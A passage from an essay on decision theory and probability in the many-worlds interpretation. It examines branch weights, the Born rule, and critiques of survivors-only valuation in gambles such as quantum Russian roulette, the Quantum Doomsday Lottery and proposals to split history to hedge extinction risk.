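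The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin gives a milder example in his 2014 critical study of Wallace's book. A student wants to study two subjects but has time for only one. On Everett's view, she can let a quantum event decide and have a successor in each. If she likes the subjects equally, she would prefer the quantum coin to either subject on its own. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this preference, because a mixture of two equally good results is exactly as good as either one.

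She also violates diachronic consistency. Once the coin has landed, neither successor minds which subject she takes, so the original student should not have minded either. She could object that her successors do mind. The one who gets "tails" might choose philosophy because her counterpart is taking physics. That seems a reasonable preference in a branching world, but Wallace's framework excludes it by letting successors care only about their own branches. But the student still has to care about weight, because some low-weight successor would end up in philosophy even if she simply enrolled in physics. She therefore has a reason to toss the coin only if she wants that successor to have more weight.

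### Does a rule for betting explain the evidence?

Other critics argue that the caring measure, even if it is the right guide to action, can't do everything that probability does in physics. Albert argues in *Probability in the Everett Picture* (2010) that physicists need to explain why experiments produce the frequencies they do, and that a proof about how believers in many worlds should bet doesn't explain this.

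In a thought experiment from Kent (2009), *One world versus many*, people live in a simulated universe with a red button. Each press deletes the simulation and starts two successors, one with a tape showing 0 and the other with a tape showing 1. The beings who run the simulations make every feeling three times as intense in the "0" successor, without the inhabitants noticing. Someone who knew this would have a reason to care three times as much about "0" as about "1", which amounts to weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

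Suppose the inhabitants try to discover the weights by pressing the button 100 times. Simulations in which between 70 and 80 of the results were 0 hold about 80 percent of the total importance, and people there will get the weights roughly right. But those simulations are only about 4 in every 100,000. Nearly everyone sees about as many zeros as ones and draws the wrong conclusion. So a measure of how much branches matter is not necessarily a guide to what people are likely to observe.

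Everettians can reply that quantum mechanics gives no definite number of branches, so there is no count by which most observers are wrong. This weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that branch weight should guide what observers expect to see. Everettians could add a postulate that it should, but Kent objects that this would settle by decree whose observations count as tests of the theory.

Dawid and Thébault (2014), in *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics*, ask what would happen if experiments went against the Born rule, for example if a radioactive isotope persistently decayed at the wrong rate. Everett's theory allows this, since every sequence of results occurs in some branch. The Deutsch–Wallace theorem only establishes how someone who believes the theory should bet, so losing those bets wouldn't refute the theory.

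They compare this to a theory on which there is a one-in-a-million chance of an afterlife, where anyone who bet on it will receive a million pounds. Betting on the afterlife is rational, because nobody can collect if there isn't one. But someone who finds out at death that there is no afterlife has no reason to give up the theory, which never implied that there would be one.

Everettians reply with a broader theorem about agents who aren't yet sure which theory is true. According to *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015), by the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam, Wallace proved that such agents should treat weights exactly as they treat ordinary probabilities when they update their beliefs. The isotope would then count against Everettian quantum mechanics in the usual way. Adlam points out that this works only if the question of what to believe is really a question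 about how to act.

Greaves tries to connect the two with a betting argument. Someone who cares about a branch to degree 0.7 will accept bets at the corresponding odds. If she then updates her beliefs on the result by any rule other than the standard one, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that loses her money in every branch. Greaves concedes that the argument doesn't apply to an agent who considers the result irrelevant and doesn't change her beliefs at all, which is the attitude that worries Dawid and Thébault.

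Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that Everettians can't postulate the Born rule, derive it or infer it from past experience. The natural reason to be rational in a particular way is that you will probably do better, but an Everettian can't give that reason until she has shown that branch weights are probabilities. On Everett's view, some agents always do the opposite of what good sense recommends and succeed anyway, and you may be one of them. Adlam and Barandes call them Costanza agents, after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld*. The betting argument has the same problem, because in some branches the bookmaker never collects.

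Baxter replies that Everettians may postulate the Born rule after all. Adlam and Barandes compare the branches to a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. They argue that the fraction 0.43 becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble, and nobody draws a branch. Baxter agrees that a fraction isn't automatically a probability, but denies that only a draw can make it one. A process that selected one result could follow any probabilities, so a draw wouldn't supply the Born rule either. He also objects to their claim that branches with Born-rule statistics are very rare. That claim is true only if we give every sequence of results equal weight, which the theory doesn't require.

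This is a good defense of the Born rule in the laboratory, but it does not settle lethal gambles. In Baxter's account, the probabilities belong to the records that later observers will hold, and a fatal branch contains no later observer. His postulate is compatible with rescaling the other branches' weights to sum to one, which leads to survivors-only valuation, or with keeping the fatal branch's weight as the probability that there will be no further record.

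All these objections are reasons to doubt Everett's theory, but none of them gives someone who believes it a reason to ignore the branches in which she dies.

### Which axiom does each rival rule break?

Greaves also supports caring about successors in proportion to branch weight by arguing that the alternatives are poor. The most natural alternative, which she calls egalitarianism, is to care equally about every successor. It fails because the number of branches depends on how finely we describe the state. Kent suggests that an agent could count future selves instead, treating two successors as distinct if their states of mind differ.

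Even if an agent could count her successors exactly, both ways of using the count would cause problems. An agent who averages over her successors violates diachronic consistency. She values a bet more if the winner will go on to make a second measurement with nothing at stake, but the winner will be indifferent to making it. An agent who adds up her successors' winnings avoids this conflict, because the winner will also want the extra measurement. But she violates branching indifference, because she would pay to keep measuring particles just to have more successors.

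Another rule squares the branch weights and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a bet pays 100 in a branch of weight 0.6 and nothing in a branch of weight 0.4. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so the bet is worth 100 × 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or about 69. If the winner then tosses a fair quantum coin with nothing at stake, there are two winning branches of weight 0.3, and the value falls to 100 × 0.18 ÷ 0.34, or about 53. Again, the agent strongly prefers that the coin not be tossed, though none of her successors cares whether it is.

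| Rule | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|
| Average over successors, counted equally | Diachronic consistency |
| Total over successors, counted equally | Branching indifference |
| Squared weights, rescaled | Diachronic consistency |
| Weight times body mass (Albert) | Diachronic consistency |
| Fairness between branches (Price) | Diachronic consistency |
| Variety between branches (Maudlin's student) | Diachronic consistency |
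| Best outcome in any branch | Solution continuity and diachronic consistency |
| No comparison of outcomes by number or weight | Ordering |

The last row is a position that Price calls outcome egalitarianism. Every outcome that occurs has the same kind of claim on the agent, and she refuses to attach numbers to these claims. She doesn't count branches, so her position doesn't require a definite number of them. But she often can't rank her options. If one gamble leaves her alive in branches of weight 0.9 and another in branches of weight 0.1, both contain a living successor and a dead one, and she has nothing further to compare.

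An agent who judges a gamble only by its best outcome ranks these gambles as equal. She violates diachronic consistency because a successor who would live under one gamble and die under the other is not indifferent between them. She violates solution continuity because she counts a very good outcome in full at any branch weight above zero, but not at all at zero.

Kent thinks no agent can reasonably be expected to have that ordering. Branches have slightly vague boundaries, so their weights are slightly vague too. An agent will therefore meet pairs of acts that she can't rank, however carefully she thinks. She can't call them equal either, because there could be a long series of acts in which each is indistinguishable in value from the next but the first is clearly better than the last. Kent also denies that she needs Wallace's axioms to act, since she can keep using the instincts and reasoning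 that evolution gave her.

This kind of vagueness isn't unique to many worlds. A coffee drinker can't taste one extra grain of sugar, though she can easily taste a spoonful. Decision theorists idealize whenever they assume exact preferences, and Kent is right that this makes it hard to regard every departure from the axioms as irrational. But vagueness about tiny differences in weight doesn't matter when someone is choosing between weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

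### Survivors-only valuation, in one step or two

The survivors-only agent uses weights, but his rule also conflicts with the axioms. The following example is original to this report.

Suppose an agent counts only the branches in which he survives. Option A gives him a sure 100. Option B gives him 200 in branches with a total weight of 0.1 and kills him in branches with a total weight of 0.9. He values B at 200, so he chooses it if these are his only options.

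Now suppose that a fair quantum coin comes first. On "heads", his successor is alive but has nothing he values, an outcome worth 0. On "tails", his successor chooses between A and B. Before the toss, the agent works out which choice he wants that successor to make, averaging over everyone who will be alive at the end:

Plan with A: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50

Plan with B: (0.5 × 0 + 0.05 × 200) ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 18

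So he plans to choose A. But after the toss, the "tails" successor applies the same rule to his own future, gets 200 for B and 100 for A, and chooses B. The choice doesn't affect the "heads" successor, so the only successor it does affect rejects the agent's plan, which breaks diachronic consistency. Before the toss, the agent would pay to commit to A, and the "tails" successor would then pay to undo that commitment.

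The reversal happens because deaths after "tails" increase the share of "heads" in the average. "Heads" has half of the surviving weight if the agent plans to choose A, but 91 percent if he plans to choose B, because most of the "tails" successors then die. The person in the "heads" branch is no better or worse off, but his worthless outcome now dominates the average. If "heads" were worth more than about 78, the agent would plan to choose B after all. So whether he wants a successor to risk death depends on how well off someone is in a branch that the successor can never affect.

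He might tell the "tails" successor to stick to the plan. But the successor would give up what he regards as a gain of 100, and no one in the other branch would benefit.

A second version of the rule avoids the conflict. The agent works backward and averages afresh at each step, counting only those who survive that step. The "tails" successor values B at 200. At the coin toss nobody dies, so the agent gives each side its full weight of 0.5:

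Plan with A: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50

Plan with B: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100

Now he wants B both before and after the toss. In effect, he adds the importance of all those who die to that of the few who survive B.

But the same final branches can also arise in a single step. One measurement with three results could leave the agent alive with nothing in weight 0.5, alive with 200 in weight 0.05 and dead in weight 0.45. These are the branches that the coin and option B produce, but without an intermediate step they are worth only about 18.

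| How the agent averages | Plan with A | Plan with B |
|---|---|---|
| Once, over all final survivors | 50 | about 18 |
| Afresh at each step | 50 | 100 |

He would refuse B if everything happened at once and accept it if the coin landed a moment earlier. This breaks state supervenience, because he assigns different values to acts that leave the world in the same physical state. It also makes the value of a gamble depend on how many steps it has, and the physics of branching provides no exact number of steps. He could decide that a new step begins whenever he has a new experience. But then taking a sleeping pill before the coin toss and sleeping until the process was over could change the value of the plan from 100 to 18.

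### The jump at zero

Both versions also break solution continuity. The survivors-only agent values option B at 200 however small its winning weight, even at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At exactly zero there are no survivors to average over, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the agent needs a separate value for certain death. If that value is below 100, he prefers A to certain death, but prefers B to A as soon as B's winning weight is above zero.

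No experimenter could tell a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero, so the agent's choice would depend on a difference that nobody can detect. In practice, he would probably never face a weight of exactly zero, because any physical device would leave him alive by accident in some branches. Suppose a malfunction leaves him injured, in a condition worth 1, in branches of weight 10⁻⁸. With a winning weight of 0.1, these branches hardly affect the average. When the winning weight falls to 10⁻⁸, they count as much as the winning branches, and the gamble is worth about 100. At 10⁻¹², it is worth about 1.

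The jump becomes a steep slope, which is mathematically better but no easier to use in practice. The agent can ignore almost any increase in the risk of death, but he has to know the weight of a one-in-a-hundred-million malfunction to choose.

### Risk aversion about the total

Belief in many worlds can change an agent's attitude to risk even if she counts every branch by its weight. In another example constructed for this report, her utility is the square root of the total value in existence. She can choose between a sure 100 and a quantum gamble that yields 250 or nothing, each with weight 1/2.

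If there is only one world, the gamble has an expected utility of

0.5 × √250 + 0.5 × √0 ≈ 7.9

and the sure 100 has a utility of √100 = 10, so she refuses. If both branches are real, there is nothing uncertain about the total. Counting each branch by its weight, it is 0.5 × 250 + 0.5 × 0 = 125, and its utility is

√125 ≈ 11.2

so she accepts. In the single world she takes square roots and then averages. In the branching world she averages first, and the square root no longer penalizes the spread between the branches.

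This doesn't happen with the usual kind of diminishing returns. If a second million does less for a person than the first, that is true in each branch separately, so the square root is applied within each branch and the gamble is worth 7.9 on either view of physics. The effect arises only if the agent cares less about further gains because of how much value exists in total, across all branches. For example, someone might think that an additional happy life matters less the more happy lives there are. Such a preference concerns the whole quantum state, like those that Price defends.

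Unlike the rival rules, her rule breaks none of Wallace's axioms as long as she faces only quantum gambles. She ranks them by their weighted total value, which is weight-following valuation with utility equal to value. The theorem requires her to have some utility function over what happens in branches, but it can differ from the one she used when she believed in a single world.

A problem arises when she also faces ordinary uncertainty. Suppose that branches with half of the weight already contain a value of 10,000. In the other half, a successor can take a sure 100 or a sealed envelope that is equally likely to contain 250 or nothing. If she considers only her own branch, she refuses the envelope, because its expected utility is about 7.9 and the sure 100 has a utility of 10. If she includes the other half, the envelope gives a weighted total of either 5,125 or 5,000, with an average utility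 of about 71.15. The sure 100 gives a total of 5,050, with a utility of about 71.06, so she should take the envelope.

To stay consistent with her earlier self, then, the successor has to track how much value there is in branches she will never see. On Everett's view there are always a great many of these, and any stake of hers is tiny compared with everything they contain. The square root is nearly linear for such small changes, so she would end up almost risk-neutral about every gamble, including those that have nothing to do with quantum mechanics.

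Her risk aversion would also no longer stop her from playing double or nothing. In a single world, an agent with square-root utility refuses to play when the chance of winning is 0.51. If both branches are real and she cares about the total across them, one round has a utility of √1.02, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for declining, so she accepts.

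## Staking or hedging a whole civilization: proposals since 2009

The players in Tegmark's and Peter Lewis's examples stake only their own lives. In 2009, on the rationality forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Christian Szegedy described a game for sixteen people called Quantum Russian Roulette. Each player puts $50,000 into a pot, gets a different four-digit binary code and goes to sleep. Four tosses of a quantum coin then pick one code. The player who has it wakes and takes the $800,000, and the other fifteen die painlessly in their sleep. Szegedy stipulated that none of the players has a family or very close friends.

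Within two years, a version appeared on the forum in which the entire Earth was at stake. A later proposal instead uses quantum chance to make humanity more likely to survive in at least one branch.

### Sixteen players and one pot

Each code comes up in branches with a total weight of 1/16, so every player has a successor who wakes up $750,000 richer. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, a reply to Szegedy, quotes his conclusion that this would be "everybody's only subjective experience" of the game. A survivors-only player should therefore accept. But if she counts every branch by its weight, her average gain in money is

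1/16 × $750,000 − 15/16 × $50,000 = $0

because the game only moves the players' own money around. A weight-following player would be risking her life for nothing.

If the game became popular, even the winners would regret it. If everyone on Earth played, every branch would contain one sixteenth of the present population. The survivors would have large bank balances, but hardly anyone would be left to make the things they wanted to buy. A player who counts only the branches where she survives still has to count this loss, because it happens in those branches.

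The reply also quotes Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, who thought that many worlds made no moral difference to the game, since branch weights give the same expected utility as ordinary probabilities. He pointed out that "there is no term in the expected utility calculation" for the appealing thought that everyone survives somewhere, and suggested that the players might as well use a digit of π to choose the winner.

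Szegedy found the idea of using a digit of π much more frightening. The digit is the same in every branch, so fifteen of the players would die in all of them. He put a large negative value on dying in every branch, but not on dying in only some.

Nesov is right about the standard calculation, but Szegedy could add a term for his preference, which concerns the whole quantum state, like Price's preference for fairness between branches. The term could subtract a million from the value of any option that leaves him with no successor at all. That would explain why he prefers quantum coins to digits of π, but not why he should play, since death in 15/16 of the weight would still count as a loss. To justify playing, he also has to leave the losing branches out of the sum.

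According to the reply, the game is attractive because people assume that exactly one successor at each branching is "really me" and that the rest are zombie-like copies whose lives they won't experience. They conclude that if the copies die, their own experience must continue through the winner. Like Greaves, the reply rejects the assumption of a single real successor.

One reader suggested a variant that avoids talk of copies. The organizers freeze all sixteen players, which we assume does no harm, then toss the coins and thaw only the winner. No losing successor ever wakes up, so the argument from the slowly flooding room doesn't apply. It still seems a bad game, because in branches with 15/16 of the total weight, someone the organizers could have thawed loses the rest of her life, which is a loss even if she isn't awake when it happens.

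### The Quantum Doomsday Lottery

Szegedy gave his players no families because grief is an obvious reason to refuse. The Quantum Doomsday Lottery, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2011, avoids grief by killing everyone along with the player. She lets quantum events choose her lottery numbers and goes to sleep. If she loses, an imaginary device obliterates the Earth, so everyone still alive afterward lives in a branch where she has won.

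The example is meant to test people's reasons. Someone who says she would play quantum roulette if it didn't upset her family should be eager to play this game. Most people aren't, so grief isn't their only objection.

Under the survivors-only formula, a player would take the lottery even for a very small gain. Suppose the present world is worth 100 to her, the same world with her as a lottery winner is worth 101, and destruction is worth 0. The winning branches have a weight of 10⁻⁸. The lottery is worth about 0.000001 when all branches are averaged by weight, but 101 when only the surviving branches count. Because 101 is more than 100, she would accept humanity's destruction in nearly all branches, by weight, to become rich.

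Similar schemes had appeared before. Bruce's network, which destroys the planet whenever anyone is unhappy, dates from 2004. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to suppose that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had failed a hundred times in a row, perhaps because it would destroy the Earth if it worked. He then asked whether its operators should keep it ready and try to fire it only after a nuclear attack or a global economic crash. The Uehiro Centre's blog post about the collider took the joke further, proposing to start it whenever the stock market fell or somebody got sick.

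"The Doomsday Lottery" says that a person who wants to play need not be confused about physics. She may simply prefer a few splendid branches to a great many ordinary ones. It calls this preference "perhaps crazy" rather than wrong, and considers anyone who seriously holds it a threat that everyone else should stop at all costs.

His main argument is that the killing achieves nothing. Without the device, the player wins in exactly the same branches, with the same weight. In the others she survives, having lost the price of a ticket, and is sad for a while. He suggested renaming the strategy "quantum sour grapes". The blogger Jeff Kaufman makes the same comparison for a two-player game in *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012). He writes that the choice between the lethal and harmless versions should depend almost entirely on whether you would rather be dead if you lost the money.

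A commenter called Yvain had made the point about disasters in reply to Yudkowsky. If one of ten branches is about to suffer a terrorist attack and the collider destroys it, the people in the other nine are no better off, since they were never going to be attacked. Nesov compared the policy to shooting yourself in the head because someone has stepped on your foot.

This argument should persuade anyone who wants good things to happen to people. It doesn't refute the agent who counts only survivors, because that agent's average does rise when the losers die. But the comparison shows that the average can rise without anyone's life going better.

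The Uehiro Centre's post defended the paradise machine by arguing that if it is bad to make your own world less likely, you should never play poker, since every deal divides the future into many improbable hands. But after a poker deal, the branches with living players still have a total weight of 1, whereas the Doomsday Lottery reduces that total because nobody survives in the losing branches. The post also noted that people in each branch would have freely chosen to wire up their accelerator. That may be true of its builders, but a lottery player who stakes the Earth does so without the consent of the other eight billion people in any branch.

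### Should a person add up her successors or average them?

Carl Shulman replied that the 2011 post dismissed the quantum gambler too quickly. People naturally form preferences about their next experience as though there would be only one. When they learn that they will have many successors, they have to translate those preferences, and it isn't obvious that they should value the total of their successors' lives rather than the average. Most people wouldn't accept a much lower standard of living in exchange for many equally poor copies of themselves, though they might if they cared about the total.

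Shulman is right that ordinary preferences don't settle the question. But his example involves creating extra copies, and branching doesn't create extra weight. Someone who adds up her successors' lives by weight therefore has no reason to become poor in order to branch more often. She differs from the averager only when some of her successors die.

Wei Dai, another member of the forum, challenged the intuition that only a crazy person would prefer a few splendid lives. In his thought experiment, a perfectly truthful being tells you that you live in a computer simulation and offers you two options. It can turn the simulation into your personal heaven, or it can do that and also run a billion copies of the original simulation, in which you live an ordinary life and die. Dai asked whether it would be crazy to choose heaven without the copies. He then supposed that the copies had already been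 running for a few minutes, and that choosing heaven alone would switch them off. He thought the two cases were essentially the same, and that the second resembled quantum suicide.

The poster replied that heaven alone seemed crazy to him, though he allowed that someone might have an argument he hadn't heard. Another reader accepted that failing to create a life is as bad as ending one. He then had to consider whether he should want as many people as possible, up to the point where their lives were barely worth living.

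Many people will reject Dai's first step because they think ending a life in progress is worse than not starting one. The Doomsday Lottery is more like his second case, since the people it endangers are already alive when the player buys her ticket. An average over a person's own successors is at most a guide to what she may do with her own life, and applying it to other people's lives would require a separate argument.

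### When the device fails

The 2011 post warns, as Bruce does, that injured losers can outweigh healthy winners. Its example is a lottery with odds of two million to one and an imaginary device that works 99.9999 percent of the time. Out of two million branches of equal weight, one contains a winner, about two contain a loser whom the device has maimed, and the rest contain no survivor. A surviving player's chance of being maimed is therefore two in three, not one in three as the post states.

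In general, if the winning branches have weight w and the device fails at a rate of ε, the maimed share of the survivors is

(1 − w)ε ÷ (w + (1 − w)ε)

One reader of *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* used the equivalent formula for the winners' share to argue that Szegedy's players had little to fear, because their winning weight of 1/16 is huge compared with any reasonable failure rate. Another reader thought the players would most likely wake up injured and $50,000 poorer. He reasoned that losers have 15/16 of the weight once the coins have landed, and that when the device kills nearly all of them, the few it only maims take over that entire share.

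The two readers are using different versions of survivors-only valuation. One version averages once at the end, while the other averages again at each step. The table shows how much their results differ for a device that fails one time in a million.

| Winning weight | Maimed share, averaging once | Maimed share, averaging at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 0.0015% | 94% |
| 1 in 2 million | 67% | almost 100% |
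| 1 in 100 million | 99% | almost 100% |

Making the device more reliable doesn't solve the problem for a player who averages at each step. However rarely it fails, a loser survives in some branch, and the average gives that survivor all the weight of the losing outcome. To avoid this, the player would need a device that never leaves anyone injured in any branch.

A device that destroys the Earth might fail harmlessly, leaving the player poor and everyone alive. That is much better for the world, but it also ruins the scheme, so the Uehiro Centre's post required breakdowns to be much rarer than wins. This is harder to achieve the longer the machine has to run. Suppose that each day, events bad enough to trigger the paradise machine occur in branches with half of the weight, and that the machine breaks down for good with weight 0.001. After 30 days, the branches with a working machine and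 unbroken good news have a weight of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, while those with a broken machine have about 0.002, so survivors with a broken machine and ordinary bad days outweigh the inhabitants of paradise by more than two million to one.

A commenter on the blog pointed out that the machine would also spare civilizations that never managed to build it or lost the ability to run it. His example was a branch in which all the intelligent people happen to die of heart attacks. The machine would select for anything that stops it from working, and most of those things have nothing to do with human happiness.

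### Searching for answers by destroying the wrong ones

The same idea would, in theory, make a very powerful computer. Some puzzles have solutions that are easy to check but that nobody knows how to find quickly. Suppose such a puzzle has one solution, 100 binary digits long. A machine generates a guess from 100 quantum coin flips, checks it, and destroys the world if the guess is wrong. The guess is right in branches with a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and everyone who survives has the answer after a single attempt.

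If the puzzle had no solution, this procedure would leave no survivors. To prevent that, the world can be allowed to survive without an answer in branches of much smaller weight, such as 2⁻²⁰⁰. If there is a solution, survivors who have it vastly outweigh those who don't, so survivors without an answer can be almost certain that the puzzle has no solution.

Postselection means keeping only the runs of a random process that end in a certain way. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PP. This class includes all puzzles of the kind just described, as well as problems that seem much harder, such as determining whether more than half of all possible guesses are correct.

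Aaronson's theorem assumes that the selection is perfect. If the world-destroying device fails once in a million times, survivors with a wrong guess outweigh those with the right one by about 10²⁴ to one. They can see that the guess is wrong and try again, but they should expect to need about 10²⁴ attempts. At a million attempts a second, that would take some 40 billion years. Plain guessing takes about 10³⁰ attempts, so a device with a failure rate of one in a million speeds up the search a millionfold, and the survivors still don't get their answer. (Even this assumes that each failure is a fresh accident. In practice, a device that has failed once has probably broken.)

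Software errors add a different danger. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made fun of people who think they can sort a list by shuffling it at random and destroying the world unless it comes out in order. Another warned that you would have to be very sure the program that checks the order had no bugs. A bug is usually the same in every branch, so if the program rejected every list, including the sorted one, no branch would survive except by accident.

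### What if there is only one world?

All these gambles look far worse if the Everett interpretation is false. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that it is true and, if it is, counts only survivors. If there is just one world, she uses ordinary expected utility and rates its destruction at −1,000,000. The status quo is worth 100, and the gamble offers an outcome worth 200 with weight or probability 0.1, and destruction otherwise.

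Many worlds: 200

One world: 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × (−1,000,000) = −899,980

Together: 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × (−899,980) ≈ −44,800

She refuses because accepting would require her to be more than 99.98 percent sure of many worlds, which is extraordinary confidence to have in any interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Her refusal depends on how bad she thinks it would be to destroy the only world there is. If she rated that at 0, the gamble would be worth 20 in a single world, and she would accept once she was more than about 44 percent sure of many worlds. So doubt about the physics protects only those who consider extinction a catastrophe when nothing survives elsewhere. Szegedy views dying everywhere this way. The calculation also requires her to measure her values on the same scale under both theories, and it isn't clear how to justify any particular scale.

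The same arithmetic applies to doubts about ethics. An agent might be certain of many worlds but give a 5 percent chance to the view that the branches she destroys count in proportion to their weight. If she also rates destruction at −1,000,000 on that view, she again gets about −44,800. Even slight doubt about survivors-only valuation therefore makes it hard to act on, at least when other people's lives are at stake.

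Szegedy suggested a harmless way to become more confident in many worlds. A trusted committee announces a 20-digit binary number and then tosses a quantum coin 20 times. If the tosses match the number, everyone watching should treat the match as million-to-one evidence for the theory, because the theory guarantees a match in some branch. Other forum members objected, as Papineau had to the ten clicks of Tegmark's gun, that a match in front of these particular people has a chance of 1 in 1,048,576 on either theory. If they are right, no run of lucky tosses can raise the agent's confidence from 95 percent to 99.98 percent.

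### Splitting history on purpose

Someone who cares whether a good outcome occurs in some branch, but not how much weight that branch has, may want to spread humanity's bets, which doesn't require destroying anything. On February 6, 2022, the forecaster Nuño Sempere proposed settling important decisions by quantum chance. Different branches would then take different paths, making it more likely that at least one would avoid extinction. He made the proposal in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, which he published on his own site and on the Effective Altruism Forum.

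Sempere wanted to use quantum coins for decisions big enough to make the risk of catastrophe differ between branches. Choosing the color of your house with a quantum coin also splits history, but a pandemic or an asteroid would threaten both branches equally.

Suppose each of two equally weighted branches has a 50 percent chance of extinction. If they must share the same fate, the chance that at least one survives is 50 percent. If their fates are independent, the chance that both perish is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, so the chance that at least one survives is 75 percent.

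| | Both survive | One survives | Neither survives | At least one survives | Expected surviving weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fate | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Independent fates | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 0.5 |

This can't make anyone safer, for the reason given in the last column. Sempere himself says that a person inside one of the branches has the same chance of survival as before.

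The 50 percent here has to come from uncertainty about something that is the same in all branches, not from quantum chance. One commenter objected that if quantum events were going to decide whether humanity died out, history would split anyway and some branches would survive without any help. Suppose instead that humanity's survival depended on whether a certain uncalculated digit of π was even. If it was odd, every branch would perish. Letting a quantum coin choose between two such digits would raise the chance of a surviving branch from 50 to 75 percent. In real life, the uncertainty might be about whether a particular policy makes a dangerous technology safer or more dangerous.

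Sempere considered two ways to introduce quantum randomness. The first was to add it everywhere and hope that some of it mattered, for example by persuading a popular random-number website to use a quantum source. He guessed that such projects might need less than 10 million in seed money. The second was to wait for a major decision between options that looked about equally good, such as whether a large foundation should invest in an AI company, and let quantum chance decide. A summer program for students had already tried this on a small scale, using quantum chance for some of its admissions, apparently in 2019.

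Using a quantum coin to choose between two policies lowers the expected surviving weight more when their chances of success are further apart. Suppose policy A has a 60 percent chance of saving humanity and policy B has an independent 50 percent chance. Choosing A gives an expected surviving weight of 0.6 and a 60 percent chance that some branch survives. Tossing a fair quantum coin to choose between them lowers the expected weight to 0.55 but raises the chance that some branch survives to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent. A weight-following agent would choose A, and would toss the coin only if the policies were equally good.

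An agent who ignores weight doesn't need a fair coin and can give B a weight of only 0.001. The chance that some branch survives is still 80 percent, and the expected surviving weight falls only from 0.6 to 0.5999. However, this hedge may be unnecessary, because history may already contain branches of weight 0.001, or far less, in which people chose B.

Another objection is that a quantum coin raises the chance that humanity perishes somewhere as well as the chance that it survives somewhere. In one commenter's example, either investing in AI research creates a 98 percent risk of catastrophe and holding back creates none, or the reverse is true, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If an ordinary coin decides, humanity has a 51 percent chance of surviving and a 49 percent chance of perishing. With a quantum coin, at least half of humanity's weight is certain to survive, but there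 is a 98 percent chance of catastrophe for the other half. If humanity's survival somewhere is good in itself, its extinction somewhere seems equally bad in itself. Sempere replied that someone whose family is in danger might care at least a little about making sure that one of them survives. This feeling is natural, and a person can have it without ignoring how many survive.

It may be better to understand the hedge as caution about the total. Let an agent's utility be the square root of humanity's surviving weight, so that losing the last half is worse than losing the first. In Sempere's example, shared fates give her

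0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5

and independent fates give her

0.25 × √1 + 0.5 × √0.5 + 0.25 × √0 ≈ 0.60

She prefers the hedge, and she does so while counting every branch by its weight.

### Do some branches survive anyway?

Sempere later added a note to his post saying that he was "no longer as excited" and quoting two comments that had changed his mind. The first said that there are so many branches that a few more splits are astronomically unlikely to determine whether anyone survives in any of them. The second pointed out that molecular noise affects how DNA recombines when the body makes eggs and sperm. Different branches therefore contain different people and, within a few centuries at most, should contain noticeably different societies, so on this view natural processes already do what he proposed.

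His defense in the discussion was that quantum noise has little effect on large events in the short run, so most branches stay closely correlated. He imagined that if no one intervenes, the branches that avoid a dangerous technology might be very strange ones, in which the first few researchers to invent it mysteriously die of aneurysms until the world notices and bans the research. That may be right, but an agent who ignores weight can't dismiss those branches for being strange, and they already contain the survivors her hedge was meant to secure. If she wants survivors in less improbable branches, she has started to care about weight.

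Miller and Turchin distinguish survival by luck from survival because of a fact that is the same in every branch. In their thought experiment, a person guesses the tenth digit of π and goes to sleep, and then seven quantum coins are tossed. He lives if his guess was right or if all seven coins land heads, so he survives in every branch if he guessed right but in only 1/128 of the branches by weight if he guessed wrong. They compare him to someone who believes that AI will probably destroy humanity, and who can survive either because he is mistaken about the danger or because humanity gets extremely lucky. In both cases there is survival in some branch whichever way the fixed fact turns out, and the fact changes only the total weight of those branches.

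In a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guessed how small that weight might be. He was discussing whether lucky branches would have enough resources to help unlucky ones. He guessed that, if a generation of humans came nowhere near to making advanced AI safe, the branches in which those same people survived would have a weight far below 2⁻⁷⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻²³), so 75 lucky coin tosses would not be enough to save them. He thought that earlier luck could do much more, because 75 tosses fifty years before the event could change which people were born.

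Two critics replied that such a low figure was hard to reconcile with working on the problem. If Soares's own existence reduces the risk by one part in ten billion, and a single quantum event could decide whether someone as useful as him is born, then one lucky toss is worth about 10⁻¹⁰. Even a toss that spares him a week's illness would be worth about 10⁻¹³, billions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. If luck mattered as little as he said, they argued, he could do more good by fighting malaria. Soares answered that he had meant the figure mainly for people who can already see the disaster arriving. For people alive in 2024, he still guessed that 75 tosses would be too few, but he wasn't sure.

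Another participant noted that part of the disagreement comes from confusing the weight of the surviving branches with uncertainty about that weight. A person may be unsure whether humanity is fairly safe in most branches or doomed in nearly all of them. Her expected surviving weight can then be large even if the weight in the second case is tiny.

An agent who ignores weight has no reason to arrange any further splits, because a surviving weight of 10⁻²³ is as good to her as one of 10⁻¹⁰. An agent who takes the square root of the total weight does have a reason, because a surviving weight of 10⁻¹⁰ has a utility of only 0.00001 for her, compared with about 0.7 for a surviving half. This holds only if she counts just the branches that descend from the present. If she also counts those that split off centuries ago, most of which her decision can't affect, her caution about the total almost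 disappears, and she too has little reason to prefer a quantum coin.

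## Catastrophes that no one lives to notice: the renewed case for counting only survivors

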